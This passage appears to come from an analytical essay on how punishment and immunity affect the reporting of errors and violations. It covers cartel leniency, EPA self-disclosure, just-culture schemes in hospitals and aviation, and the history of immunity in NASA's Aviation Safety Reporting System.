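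Justice Department officials reported in 2001 that leniency applications had risen more than tenfold since 1993. The increase alone does not show that companies formed fewer cartels, because nobody can count secret cartels. If leniency improves both detection and deterrence, discoveries should jump when the program begins and later fall as fewer companies risk joining a cartel. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, modeled cartel behavior, tested the predictions against every federal cartel indictment and similar charge over 20 years, and found a pattern consistent with both effects. The test is indirect, however, and a similar analysis of the European Commission's first leniency program, from 1996, found no evidence that the program had made price-fixing harder.

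Economists have estimated that 80 to 90 percent of leniency applications in the United States arrived after the Justice Department had opened an investigation. Theorists have also shown that leniency can lead to more cartels under some conditions, for example if handling confessions leaves officials less time for their own investigations. Competition Policy International (2019), an antitrust publisher, devoted several articles to a perceived decline in leniency applications. Such a decline could mean fewer cartels or fewer confessions.

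### Polluters that report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995 to reduce or waive penalties for companies that find a violation through their own audits, disclose it, correct it and take steps to prevent another. The conditions limit abuse. A company generally has to disclose within 21 days of finding the violation, and before a regulator would probably have found it anyway. It cannot use the policy for repeated violations or ones that caused serious harm.

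Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. Toffel and Short (2007) reviewed earlier research in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* and concluded that companies were most likely to come forward when they feared getting caught. Facilities disclosed more often if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer attention. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts this pattern, since each of these events makes silence seem riskier. However, many of the disclosures concerned missing paperwork, and other researchers argued that the policy offered companies too little in return to attract reports of significant violations.

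Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School and the legal scholar Jodi Short then examined what happened after companies disclosed violations. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), they compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that had not. They matched each discloser with facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years, and followed both groups for up to five years.

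Accidental and other abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, fell by 20 percent at the disclosing facilities relative to the others, or by about 0.35 releases a year from an earlier average of 1.7. Inspections of the disclosing facilities also fell, by 17 percent. The improvement came mainly from facilities with clean records, where releases and inspections each fell by 23 percent. At facilities with recent violations, releases fell by 7 percent, which was not statistically significant, and inspections did not measurably change.

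These results count against the fear that discounts encourage companies to pollute. But facilities chose whether to disclose, and matching on past records cannot rule out that the disclosers had, for instance, recently hired better managers. Facilities also report their own toxic releases, so some of the drop could reflect less complete reporting, although companies that had just volunteered a violation seem unlikely to start hiding releases. And because every facility in the study could use the policy, the comparison cannot show how many would not have disclosed without the discount, or whether the discount weakened deterrence elsewhere.

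Regulators' suspicion can act as a hidden penalty for disclosure. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that a disclosure would make him more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area probably makes them in others. A former EPA attorney said the agency tended to treat disclosures as a warning sign. Inspections of facilities that disclosed violations fell on average, but a company that had heard such remarks might reasonably have stayed silent.

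### Where punishment and reporting can coexist

An organization can punish errors and still receive reports if people are clearly better off reporting an error than hiding it. A small advantage on paper may not be enough, because people guess at their chance of being caught and worry about consequences that the organization does not control. Leape's claim that punishment leads people to conceal errors is therefore true of some penalties and not others.

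How much punishment an organization can keep depends mostly on its chance of finding the error without a report. When observers can see a violation, as with hand washing, the hospital can impose the penalties that Wachter and Pronovost proposed and lose few reports. When an error leaves a trace that an auditor might find, a much lower penalty for people who report it can preserve both reporting and some deterrence. For an error with a 1 percent chance of discovery, even a 50-day penalty for concealment averages half a day. The penalty for reporting would have to be less than that, so the hospital loses very little deterrence if it waives the penalty, as Leape wanted.

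## Just culture: punishing some acts and not others

Supporters of a just culture want to punish people who act recklessly and protect everyone else who reports. They reject two extremes. In 1978 the English judge Lord Denning ruled that a single lapse can justify dismissal in some jobs, because they demand so much skill and carry so much danger. Reason answered that every pilot and control room operator makes errors, so employers who followed this ruling would eventually have to dismiss them all. In his foreword to GAIN's guide, he also criticized the "no-blame" policies of the 1990s because they left people who deliberately and often repeatedly did dangerous things unchallenged, and gave managers no proper way to tell culpable acts from innocent ones.

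### Reason's culpability tree

Reason's method is a decision tree that investigators apply separately to each unsafe act that contributed to an accident or a serious near miss. They first ask whether the person intended both the act and the harm. If so, the act is sabotage or something like it, and probably a matter for the courts.

Next, investigators ask whether the person had taken an unauthorized substance and, if so, whether it was for a medical condition. The co-pilot who misheard the clearance near Nairobi in 1975 had picked up a tapeworm on holiday and was treating himself with unauthorized drugs that caused drowsiness and nausea. Reason calls this reprehensible, but less so than taking drugs for pleasure.

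Investigators then ask whether the person was knowingly breaking a safe operating procedure. If so, they check whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Breaking an unworkable rule to get the job done is a "system-induced violation", while breaking a good one is a "possible reckless violation". Reason also considers a slip more culpable if the person was knowingly breaking a rule at the time, because people should realize that violations make errors more likely and their consequences worse.

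If none of this applies, investigators use the *substitution test*, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. They ask whether someone else from the same field, with comparable qualifications and experience, would have acted differently in the person's place, seeing events as they looked at the time. Johnston argued that if the answer is probably no, blaming the person only obscures the faults in the system. Reason suggests also asking the person's peers whether they could be sure of not making the same error.

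When a worker fails the test, investigators look for gaps in training, selection or experience, and consider negligence only if they find none. The technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash in London would have failed the test because he had acquired bad working habits. But he was largely self-taught and poorly supervised, and the inquiry found him hardworking and keen to do a good job. Reason therefore treats his mistake as a system-induced error.

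Finally, they check whether the person has a history of unsafe acts. Some people are much more absent-minded than others, and Reason thinks someone with such a history needs training or a different job, but is no more to blame for the latest slip.

Reason's tree places possible reckless violations and possible negligent errors in a gray area between the acts he would punish severely and those he considers blameless. He asks for careful judgment in these cases, so the tree provides no rule for handling many of the hardest ones.

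Other organizations have adapted it. The *Decision making chart* from Traficom, the Finnish transport regulator, stays close to the original. The version in *A guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart*, from the British rail operator Network Rail, has separate tests for deliberate harm, foresight, substitution and personal history. England's National Health Service published a similar guide in 2018. According to Ireland's public health service (HSE, 2022), the investigator Bill Kirkup called that guide's intention laudable but its execution lamentable, because its questions are not ordered by how often each cause occurs. A manager who follows it considers deliberate harm first, though ordinary slips are far more common.

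### Marx's classes of conduct

David Marx, an aircraft engineer who became a lawyer, brought the idea to American hospitals. His *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001) described four overlapping kinds of conduct: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. A doctor who writes 100 mg on a prescription instead of 10 mg has made an error and may also be negligent, since a careful doctor should have noticed. The doctor is reckless only if they consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

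Marx later reduced the scheme to three classes, which he explained to Robert Wachter in *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview on PSNet, a US government patient safety website. *Human error* is inadvertent, like drifting above the speed limit without noticing. *At-risk behavior* is a shortcut that people have persuaded themselves is acceptable, such as working from memory or not confirming a patient's identity. *Reckless behavior* is a choice to endanger others, such as driving drunk. Marx would coach people out of at-risk behavior and punish only recklessness. He said nurse managers regard at-risk behavior as the biggest contributor to harm, so most of the difficult decisions concern that class.

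Marx had a practical reason for not punishing every deliberate violation. One US airline found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing breach of company policy. Most of the breaches were shortcuts that had become normal, and the staff did not realize how much risk they were adding. Marx argued that if an employer punishes all such breaches, employees will falsely report that they were following the procedure. The employer may then look for a fault in the procedure, unaware that employees had not followed it.

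Company policies can differ widely in which acts they punish. Marx quotes a US airline's 1996 policy under which employees lost five days' pay if their error of judgment caused a mishap, even if they reported it within ten minutes. The penalty for negligence was dismissal. An international airline, by contrast, promised in its policy not to blame employees except for deliberate violence or damage, reckless disregard for safety, or failure to report.

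### One medication error, two verdicts

Suppose a ward has two patients named Miller, and a nurse gives one of them the other's blood pressure tablet. The rules require nurses to check the name and date of birth on the patient's wristband. Whether the two schemes agree depends on how the error happened:

| What the nurse did | Reason's tree | Marx's three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the date of birth, as a colleague easily might | Blameless error | Human error: no punishment |
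| Misread it in a way that few well-trained colleagues would | Possible negligent error | Human error: no punishment |
| Skipped the check, feeling sure which patient this was | Possible reckless violation | At-risk behavior: coaching |
| Skipped the check, knowing there were two Millers and unsure which this was | Possible reckless violation | Reckless behavior: punishment |

The sharpest disagreement is over the nurse who skipped the check in good faith. The deciding fact under Reason's scheme is that the nurse knowingly broke a workable rule, while for Marx it is whether the nurse knew about the danger.

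Marx discussed a similar case in his primer. A hospital worker knew she had to label blood samples at the bedside. The bright lights annoyed the patient, so the worker turned them off quickly and labeled the tubes at the nurses' station. She picked up another patient's tube by mistake, and her own patient later had a moderately severe reaction to a transfusion. Marx classed this as a negligent error combined with an intentional violation, but not as recklessness, because she had not perceived a significant risk. By Reason's rule about slips made during a violation, her mistake was more culpable than the same mix-up would have been at the bedside.

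Habit can narrow the gap between Reason and Marx. Reason accepts that some shortcuts become so automatic that nobody consciously decides to take them, and in GAIN's account of his decision tree, investigators ask whether the behavior had become part of local working practice. If every nurse on the ward skips the check, the verdict might be milder. Reason also moved closer to Marx when he later added a *foresight test*, in which investigators ask whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognize as making a dangerous error more likely. However, this nurse may have been less aware of the danger than the average one.

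Lawyers disagree about whether punishment can deter negligence. Marx thought that hospitals would gain more from hearing about negligent errors than from punishing them, and cited large reductions in accidents in aviation and industry. But he gave no figures, and the programs he credited also rewarded safe behavior, so it's unclear how much of the reductions came from not punishing negligence.

These disagreements matter to a nurse deciding whether to report. Suppose the hospital punishes recklessness with the loss of 20 days' pay and doesn't punish at-risk behavior. The nurse who skipped the check in good faith thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the manager will call it reckless, so the expected penalty for reporting is 5 days' pay. If concealment carries a 10 percent chance of losing 20 days' pay, its expected penalty is only 2 days' pay, and the nurse says nothing. The hospital loses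 the report even if the manager would have applied the policy leniently.

### Where the 10 percent figure comes from

Reason's estimate that about 10 percent of the actions contributing to bad events are culpable, which suggests that most staff have little to fear, rests on thin evidence. In 1997 Reason wrote that "perhaps 90 per cent or more" of unsafe acts were blameless, and offered only "experience suggests" in support. In his 2004 foreword for GAIN he attributed the 10 percent figure to "general indications" from a number of aviation organizations that had begun to separate culpable acts from blameless ones. He did not name them, say how many acts they had judged or explain what criteria they had used.

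The share of unsafe acts judged culpable could vary a lot with the criteria used. Take the airline where knowing violations featured in half of all maintenance mishaps, and suppose each of those mishaps included one violation. Violations would then make up 10 percent of all unsafe acts if a typical mishap involved five such acts, or 25 percent if it involved two. An investigator who treated every knowing violation as culpable would report those percentages, while one who followed Marx would excuse most violations and report a much lower share.

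The estimate also covers only acts that the organizations knew about. People have more reason to hide reckless acts than innocent ones, so the culpable share of all unsafe acts could be higher. And the figure is an average, so someone who has just skipped a check may have a chance of punishment well above 10 percent.

### The European Union's legal version

Regulation 376/2014, which has applied in European aviation since November 2015, protects the people named in a report as well as those who write it. Employers may not penalize them, and nobody may use the report against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. National authorities may not bring legal proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent breaches of the law that they learn about only through a report.

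The European Union withdraws these protections in two situations. The first is "wilful misconduct". The second is a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk, combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

The regulation's wording is open to some of the same disputes as Reason's and Marx's schemes. Its definition of just culture excludes "wilful violations", while the exception refers to "wilful misconduct", which it does not define. A mechanic who takes a shortcut that everyone in the hangar takes has broken a rule on purpose, but may not have committed misconduct. Each organization has to consult staff representatives and then write internal rules for applying these principles.

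National criminal law takes precedence over the ban on proceedings. Suppose an air traffic controller reports having inadvertently cleared two aircraft onto the same runway. The employer is not allowed to penalize the controller for it. But if negligently endangering aircraft is a crime in that country, a prosecutor may still be able to bring charges. Anyone who was hurt can also sue, subject to national law. Member states may extend the protection to civil and criminal proceedings, and they must make sure that aviation and judicial authorities agree in advance on how to balance the administration of justice against the need for safety information. A later declaration on just culture from the EU's railway agency, ERA (2022), is not legally binding, applies only within organizations and does not override national courts either.

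Every member state must designate a body to oversee the protections and receive staff reports of violations. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) identified 11 member states that had failed to do so, and the Commission opened infringement cases. The report also found that in small organizations, colleagues could often work out from the circumstances who was involved in an event, even with the names removed.

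### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, objects that all these schemes focus on the wrong problem. In his view, culpability is a judgment made by somebody with authority, not a property that investigators discover in an act, and words such as "reasonable" and "prudent" leave that person plenty of discretion. He therefore cares less about where the line is than about who draws it, whether they understand the work, and whether they stand to gain from the decision.

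*Why Do We Blame?*, a chapter of Dekker's book *Just Culture*, considers the idea that organizations sacrifice individual workers to protect their own property or reputation. A chief executive who bought two incompatible models of morphine pump, for example, has an interest in finding that the nurse was careless. Dekker notes, though, that people easily slide into thinking blame is all about power.

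Marx's own remarks support part of the objection. He told PSNet that nobody can proclaim which behavior is reckless, because the local culture ultimately decides. Everyone would call a surgeon reckless for not scrubbing before an operation, but hospitals tolerate the same surgeon's poor hand hygiene on ward rounds. Marx also used a questionnaire in which staff judged a failure to clean hands. The offender was a nurse in one version and a doctor in the other, and staff had "radically different views" of what accountability should look like, which suggests that they were judging the offender's job title as well as the conduct.

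Somebody has to draw the line as long as an organization punishes anyone, and written criteria can still help despite Dekker's objection. A manager who must explain why a nurse failed the substitution test has less freedom than one who can just call the nurse careless. Organizations can also take the decision away from managers with a stake in it. Reason proposed that a "jury" of peers judge whether a procedure was workable and whether others would have made the same error. He reported that several US airlines used a method designed by Marx to guide their disciplinary review boards, with the backing of the machinists' union.

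### How the outcome changes the judgment

Even a disinterested panel knows how the event ended. In a 1975 experiment on *hindsight bias*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those not told how the war ended, even when he asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known the result.

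*Outcome bias* is the mistake of judging a decision by its result even when you know everything the decision-maker knew. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with choices such as whether to operate on a patient. Participants rated the same decision as worse when it turned out badly, although those who were asked said outcomes should not count.

Professional knowledge doesn't remove outcome bias. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues gave anesthesiologists pairs of case reports that were identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one version and permanent in the other. The doctors were less likely to call the care appropriate when the injury was permanent. This casts some doubt on Reason's substitution test, which relies on the judgment of peers like these. However, the anesthesiologists were rating written cases, not deciding whether a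 colleague should lose a job.

Some employers have built outcome bias into their rules. Parkland Hospital in Dallas used to give nurses points for medication errors, and Marx reproduces the scale. A nurse could get between 4 and 17 points for the type of error, the way the drug was given and the class of drug. The outcome added 5 points if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. So the worst error earned 22 points and a written warning if it did no harm, while the most trivial earned 74 points, enough for dismissal, if the patient died.

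PSNet's *Making Just Culture a Reality*, an account of reforms at a Minnesota hospital group, describes staff frustration with leaders' decisions that seem inconsistent and irrational. Marx's remedy is to treat a reckless act the same way whether or not it causes harm. A panel could also judge the event from an account that omits the outcome. That should work for near misses and minor injuries, but not for a death that everyone in the hospital has heard about, because the panel would already know the outcome.

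The preamble to the EU regulation says that countries should not prosecute officials who analyze reports at national aviation authorities over decisions that were appropriate at the time and only later proved wrong. The regulation gives no such specific assurance to pilots or controllers, who must rely on the general rule that their actions should be commensurate with their experience and training.

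### Restorative just culture

Dekker's alternative is a *restorative just culture*. After an event, the organization first asks who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need, rather than which rule someone broke and how severe the penalty should be. Mersey Care, an NHS trust in north-west England, is the best-known organization to have adopted this approach.

In the case of the two Millers, the patient needs treatment, an explanation and an apology. The nurse may be distressed and need support, but also has to give an honest account and help prevent a repeat. The hospital has to find out why nurses skip the check. People still have to answer for what they did, by explaining it and helping to repair the harm. This resembles what AvMA says many injured patients want. It could also encourage reporting, since a nurse would no longer have to guess whether a manager will call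 the lapse at-risk or reckless.

Critics reply that this leaves serious misconduct unanswered. Reason's case for punishing a few people applies here, although it predates Dekker's restorative version. He wrote that front-line workers usually know who the habitual rule-breakers are, and that seeing them get away with it damages morale and the credibility of the disciplinary system. Colleagues are also among the people a reckless worker is most likely to endanger, so a justified dismissal protects them. Marx said that every organization he knew of, including those that called themselves blame-free, would discipline someone for being reckless with other people's safety.

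In one of Marx's cases, a laboratory technologist was supposed to have a second person check a unit of blood before she issued it. The only person available was a supervisor she disliked, so she skipped the check and forged an absent colleague's initials. The blood happened to be correct, and the colleague noticed the forgery and reported it. The colleague may be owed an apology, but no patient was hurt, so no patient has needs to meet. Future patients are most at risk, and a process that starts from the harm already done can easily overlook them.

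A supporter of restorative practice could answer that future patients need protection too, and that the hospital can take the technologist off the work for safety without calling it punishment. Marx makes a similar distinction for people who keep making errors, and suggests retraining or a more suitable job. But losing the job would be just as bad for the technologist whatever the hospital called it, and she would have the same reason to hide the next forgery. A restorative process also cannot do much with someone who refuses to give an honest account.

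## Immunity in the United States Aviation Safety Reporting System

Between 1968 and 1979 the FAA promised immunity to people who reported hazards, let the promise lapse, renewed it and then narrowed it. Partway through, it also made NASA responsible for receiving the reports. The changes in reporting that followed each step give some idea of how much immunity and confidentiality each matter.

### Near midair collisions, 1968 to 1971

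The FAA had asked pilots since 1959 to report near midair collisions. It believed that many did not because they feared enforcement action, and that those who did often left out useful details. Under its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the FAA promised that nobody involved in a reported near collision would face enforcement or discipline. This covered both crews and the controller, even if a later investigation found that they had broken a rule, and there was no exception for recklessness.

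The program offered very little confidentiality. Pilots were supposed to report the event to air traffic control by radio and then mail a form with their name, address and signature. The FAA would keep names from the public if the reporter asked in writing, but it still knew who the pilots were and had the power to punish them.

The FAA had planned a one-year study, but its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) called the reporting successful and extended the immunity for a year. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the immunity again, to the end of 1971, so that the agency could measure the effect of changes it was making in response to the first year's reports. According to an FAA chronology on the website aiREFORM, most of the hazardous encounters in 1968 took place in crowded airspace near large airports, where aircraft under air traffic control mixed with others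 flying visually.

The FAA ended the immunity on December 31, 1971. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that the number of reports then fell dramatically, and that the FAA abandoned the program because it was receiving too few to be useful. He says the immunity lasted about a year, but the FAA's circulars show that it lasted four years. He also relies on congressional hearings in 1979 at which aviation groups were defending immunity. Reporting may well have collapsed, but he gives no yearly counts to show by how much.

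The reporting procedure changed along with immunity. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) canceled the postage-free form, so pilots now had to report by radio, by telephone or to a district office. Some may have stopped because reporting had become more trouble. The FAA did say it would respond to reports in a "positive rather than disciplinary" way, but if fear caused the drop in reports, this assurance was not an adequate substitute for a promise of immunity.

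### The handover to NASA

In May 1975, five months after the TWA crash, the FAA opened a program for reports of any hazard in the airspace. It again offered immunity to people who reported promptly and to others involved in the event, this time with exceptions for crimes, accidents, recklessness, gross negligence and willful misconduct. Pilots largely ignored the program. AOPA writes that it had received no reports after six months, but Eisenbraun says that the number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, which implies that the FAA had received at least a few.

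Pilots did not trust the FAA to receive their reports. Some aviation groups believed that it had manipulated or left out data from the near-collision study, and the Air Line Pilots Association told the agency that it could not be the recipient. Pilots had also seen the earlier immunity expire, which may help explain why a similar promise worked in 1968 and failed in 1975.

The FAA then turned to NASA, which studied human error in aviation and had no power to punish anyone. General Aviation News (2012) repeats a well-known story that three pilots and a doctor worked out the new system in four days around a dining room table. The main organizations of pilots and controllers asked for some changes, including the removal of airline names and aircraft models from the database, before endorsing the system and recommending that their members take part.

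NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. An early account, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter. The system was soon receiving more than 5,000 a year, although its designers had expected 2,000.

The terms of the immunity hardly changed when NASA took over, so immunity cannot explain the rise in reporting. The main changes were that the reports went to an agency that could not punish pilots, this agency removed their names, and their own organizations told them to take part. The effects of these changes are hard to separate because the pilots' union would not have supported a system in which the FAA received the reports.

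William Reynard, a lawyer who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, distinguished two kinds of immunity. *Use immunity* means that the authorities will not use a report against the people in it, although they can still punish them on other evidence. *Transactional immunity* means that a person who reports an event escapes discipline for it, even if the authorities have other evidence. Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* concluded that a reporting system could conceivably succeed without transactional immunity, but that use immunity was essential. He noted that the aviation community had not specifically asked for the waiver of discipline in 1975 and 1976. Linda Connell, another director of the system, disagreed about the waiver's importance and told *General Aviation News* that immunity had been "the big incentive".

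### The path of a report

One moonless night in the late 1970s, a pilot flying visually over Boulder City, Nevada, asked controllers for permission to enter the airspace around Las Vegas. They cleared the pilot to descend to 3,500 feet and later gave the pilot a heading. Worried about the surrounding mountains, the pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before a controller replied that it was 4,800 feet. The pilot landed safely and described the flight in a report to NASA.

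NASA staff first screen each report to see whether they can keep it confidential. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) requires them to send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with copies of both to the FAA. These reports still carry the reporter's name. Reynard wrote that NASA told these reporters that it had passed on their reports and why they had lost their protection. Screeners also pick out urgent hazards for faster handling.

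The report then goes to an analyst with experience of the relevant work, such as flying airliners or controlling air traffic. In 1979 analysts needed to telephone the reporter for about 16 percent of reports, and they reached about 70 percent of those people. In the Las Vegas case, an analyst might have asked how the pilot had understood the controller's instruction. But the analyst could not have called the controller too, because ASRS rules prohibited analysts from checking a report with anyone but the reporter.

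Once the analyst has enough information, NASA makes the report anonymous and mails the date-stamped identification strip back to the reporter. In 1979 it aimed to remove the identifying details within 72 hours of receiving a report. In Reynard's time, the envelope also contained a letter of thanks, two blank forms and the latest issue of the system's newsletter, so reporters quickly learned that someone had read what they wrote. After returning the strip, however, NASA can no longer telephone the reporter with further questions.

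Analysts also record what contributed to the event and what kept it from becoming an accident. At Las Vegas, the pilot's repeated questions might count as a "recovery" factor. A second analyst checks the work before the report enters the database.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, but it can send an alert to an organization that can. The Las Vegas report was the second about pilots sent toward high ground at 3,500 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed the local procedures. According to NASA, the system has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts in 50 years, or about one for every 280 reports.

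### What the FAA waives today

Pilots now have two protections, which differ in scope. One is use immunity under 14 CFR 91.25, which bans the use of reports in enforcement. Except in cases involving crimes or accidents, the ban applies even if the pilot broke a rule deliberately or sent the report a month late.

The second protection, the waiver of penalties, is a form of transactional immunity. The FAA's 2021 guidance, Advisory Circular 00-46F, says that the agency will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

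1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a case that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
3. No FAA enforcement action has found that the person committed a violation in the five years before the event.
4. The person proves that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

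The FAA may still record that the pilot committed a violation. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake in 2026, reports it on time and meets the other conditions. If the FAA finds a violation, it waives the penalty. If the pilot makes a similar mistake in 2028, the earlier finding rules out a second waiver, and the FAA can suspend the pilot's certificate. The finding does not discourage reporting, because the FAA can make it whether or not the pilot reports. It also preserves some deterrence, since a pilot with a recent finding risks the full penalty next time.

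In the inequality for deciding whether to report, the ban on using reports brings the penalty for reporting close to zero. The waiver adds a benefit that grows with the chance that the FAA would discover the violation anyway. If the penalty would be a 30-day suspension, a pilot who sees a 50 percent chance of discovery saves an average of 15 days by reporting, while one who sees a 1 percent chance saves about a third of a day. The waiver therefore most encourages pilots to report errors that a controller has already noticed. When nobody else has noticed, pilots gain less from it, and confidentiality probably matters more.

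### The dispute of 1979

The original waiver was much broader. If anyone filed a timely report about an event, the FAA took no disciplinary action against anybody involved. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether a report existed, and it stopped investigating if one did. A pilot could therefore escape punishment because a controller had filed a report.

On March 16, 1979, Langhorne Bond announced that the FAA would abolish the waiver while keeping the reports anonymous. He argued that NASA had proved it could protect reporters' identities, so they no longer needed immunity. If somebody else saw a pilot break a rule, the FAA would be free to act on that person's evidence, even if the pilot had reported the incident.

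Bond's main evidence was that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the immunity had blocked another 116, about a quarter of the total. Enforcement actions against airlines and their staff had fallen by 22 percent although traffic had grown. Bond said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. He added that it did not much matter if his change ended the reporting system, because the FAA already knew about most of the problems it identified.

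John Winant, who headed the National Business Aircraft Association and chaired the system's advisory subcommittee, replied that NASA had received 16,000 reports in less than three years, largely because of the waiver. More than 11,000 of them involved human error. ASRS managers had also examined a sample of the FAA's inquiries from 1978. Of about 3,300 inquiries, only 175, or just over 5 percent, matched a reported event. The waiver did not apply to 21 of those cases, which FAA staff seem to have dropped because they did not know the rules. Representative John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that about 28 percent of the blocked actions failed because the agency did not ask NASA within 45 days.

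The figures of a quarter and 5 percent are compatible because Bond counted cases against airline pilots that the FAA would otherwise have pursued, while the managers counted all inquiries, which probably included many that would never have led to a penalty. Bond's figure is the better measure of lost enforcement, though Burton's finding suggests that better administration could have recovered some of the blocked cases.

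Eisenbraun makes a weaker argument from the same data. Only about 3 percent of the 5,500 reports a year concerned FAA enforcement matters, so he concludes that the other 97 percent had nothing to do with violations. But the 3 percent seems to come from the 175 matches, which include only events the FAA was already asking about. A report from a pilot who broke a rule without anyone noticing would be among the 97 percent.

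In theory, pilots would have been no worse off for reporting under Bond's plan, because the FAA still could not have seen their reports. But many people in aviation did not understand this or did not believe it. John O'Donnell, the president of the Air Line Pilots Association, said that nobody would describe an incident in detail and "then have the FAA build a case against him". Burton had warned Bond that the average user, already suspicious of the FAA, might not understand the difference between immunity and anonymity.

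Burton's subcommittee held a hearing in April and was not satisfied with Bond's answers. Before it could hold a second, Bond agreed to delay the change and negotiate with the advisory subcommittee. The compromise took effect on July 1, 1979. It kept the waiver for people who reported and ended it for everyone else involved. Reporters now had to prove they had filed on time and could not have a previous violation on record since 1975, a period later shortened to the five years before the event. The FAA could complete its investigation and record a finding. In return, it wrote its earlier promise not to use the reports into its regulations.

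Reynard thought the compromise probably saved the system. He wrote that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting program.

### Immunity compared with confidentiality

These changes produced several combinations of who received reports and what protection reporters had, though nobody designed the changes as an experiment. The earliest combination dates from 1956, when the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules, invited reports of near collisions.

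| Period | Who received reports | Protection from discipline | What happened to reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1959 | Civil Aeronautics Board | No use of the report, but punishment possible on other evidence | Enough reports that the board thought more would be repetitive |
| 1968–1971 | FAA | Immunity for everyone involved | Successful, according to the FAA |
| From 1972 | FAA | No immunity | A dramatic fall, according to Eisenbraun |
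| 1975–1976 | FAA | Immunity for everyone involved, with exceptions | Few reports or none |
| 1976–1979 | NASA | Nearly the same as in 1975 | More than 5,000 reports a year |
| Since July 1979 | NASA | No use of the report, and a conditional waiver for the reporter | Long-term growth |

The 1956 program is the closest precedent for what Bond wanted. According to the FAA's *Voluntary Pilot Report of Near Mid-Air ("Near-Miss") Collision* (1959), the board promised to keep names in strict confidence and accepted anonymous reports, but the authorities could still act on other evidence. The board ended the program after three years because it was learning little new. Confidentiality and use immunity were therefore enough to bring in some reports, but without a count it is unclear whether a waiver would have brought in many more. Airlines had already tried collecting anonymous reports themselves.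 According to the FAA chronology quoted in Brown's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), those efforts failed because pilots feared federal discipline, from which an airline could not protect them.

Reports to NASA kept growing after the compromise. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives an annual total of 32,000, nearly six times the level of the late 1970s. Reynard also reports growth, from a cumulative total of about 17,000 reports by the time of the compromise to over 297,000 by the mid-1990s, an average of more than 17,000 a year in between. This average could hide a temporary fall after July 1979, but the narrower waiver clearly did no serious lasting damage to the system.

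This growth counts against the claim that immunity for everyone involved was vital. It does not show that pilots would have kept reporting without any waiver, because the compromise kept one for the people who reported. The new rule may even have increased the number of reports. Before 1979 one report protected a whole crew, but afterward the captain and the co-pilot each needed a receipt. Eisenbraun predicted that these extra reports could keep the total up even if people stopped reporting some events. If every two-pilot crew had gone from sending one report to two, the number of reports would only have doubled, but it rose sixfold. More flying and wider awareness of the system may account for some of the rest.

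The growth also did not extend to controllers. They had sent 44.5 percent of the first 14,000 or so reports, nearly as many as pilots. At a total of 5,500 reports a year, that is about 2,400 from controllers. NASA's *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons* (1996) lists only 83 reports from controllers among the 2,568 that arrived in March 1996, a rate of about 1,000 a year. Pilots sent 2,452 that month.

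John Leyden, the president of the controllers' union, had warned in 1979 that controllers would be reluctant to report if doing so could get colleagues or pilots into trouble. The decline fits his warning, but one month's figures are weak evidence. Another possible cause is that in 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers, and their union, which had supported the reporting system, lost the right to represent them. In February 2026 controllers sent 266 of 8,846 reports, or 3 percent, but by then they had a separate program, ATSAP, with its own protections.

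The evidence that reporters need a trusted recipient is stronger than the evidence that they need a waiver. The clearest evidence for a trusted recipient is the rise in reports when NASA took over. The fall in reports after 1971 suggests that immunity matters too, at least when people have to report to the agency that can punish them. NASA has never run the system without a waiver, so its history cannot show how many reports confidentiality alone would bring in. The FAA says nobody has breached that confidentiality since NASA took over.

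### Who is missing from the sample

Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53 percent of the system's reports in February 2026, while mechanics sent 3 percent. These shares don't show how often each group makes errors, because a pilot usually knows about a wrong altitude within minutes, but a mechanic may never learn that a bolt was loose. Private pilots were also underrepresented in the early years, when most reports from outside the airlines and the military came from professionally flown aircraft. The database therefore held less information about the weather problems that amateurs face when flying visually.

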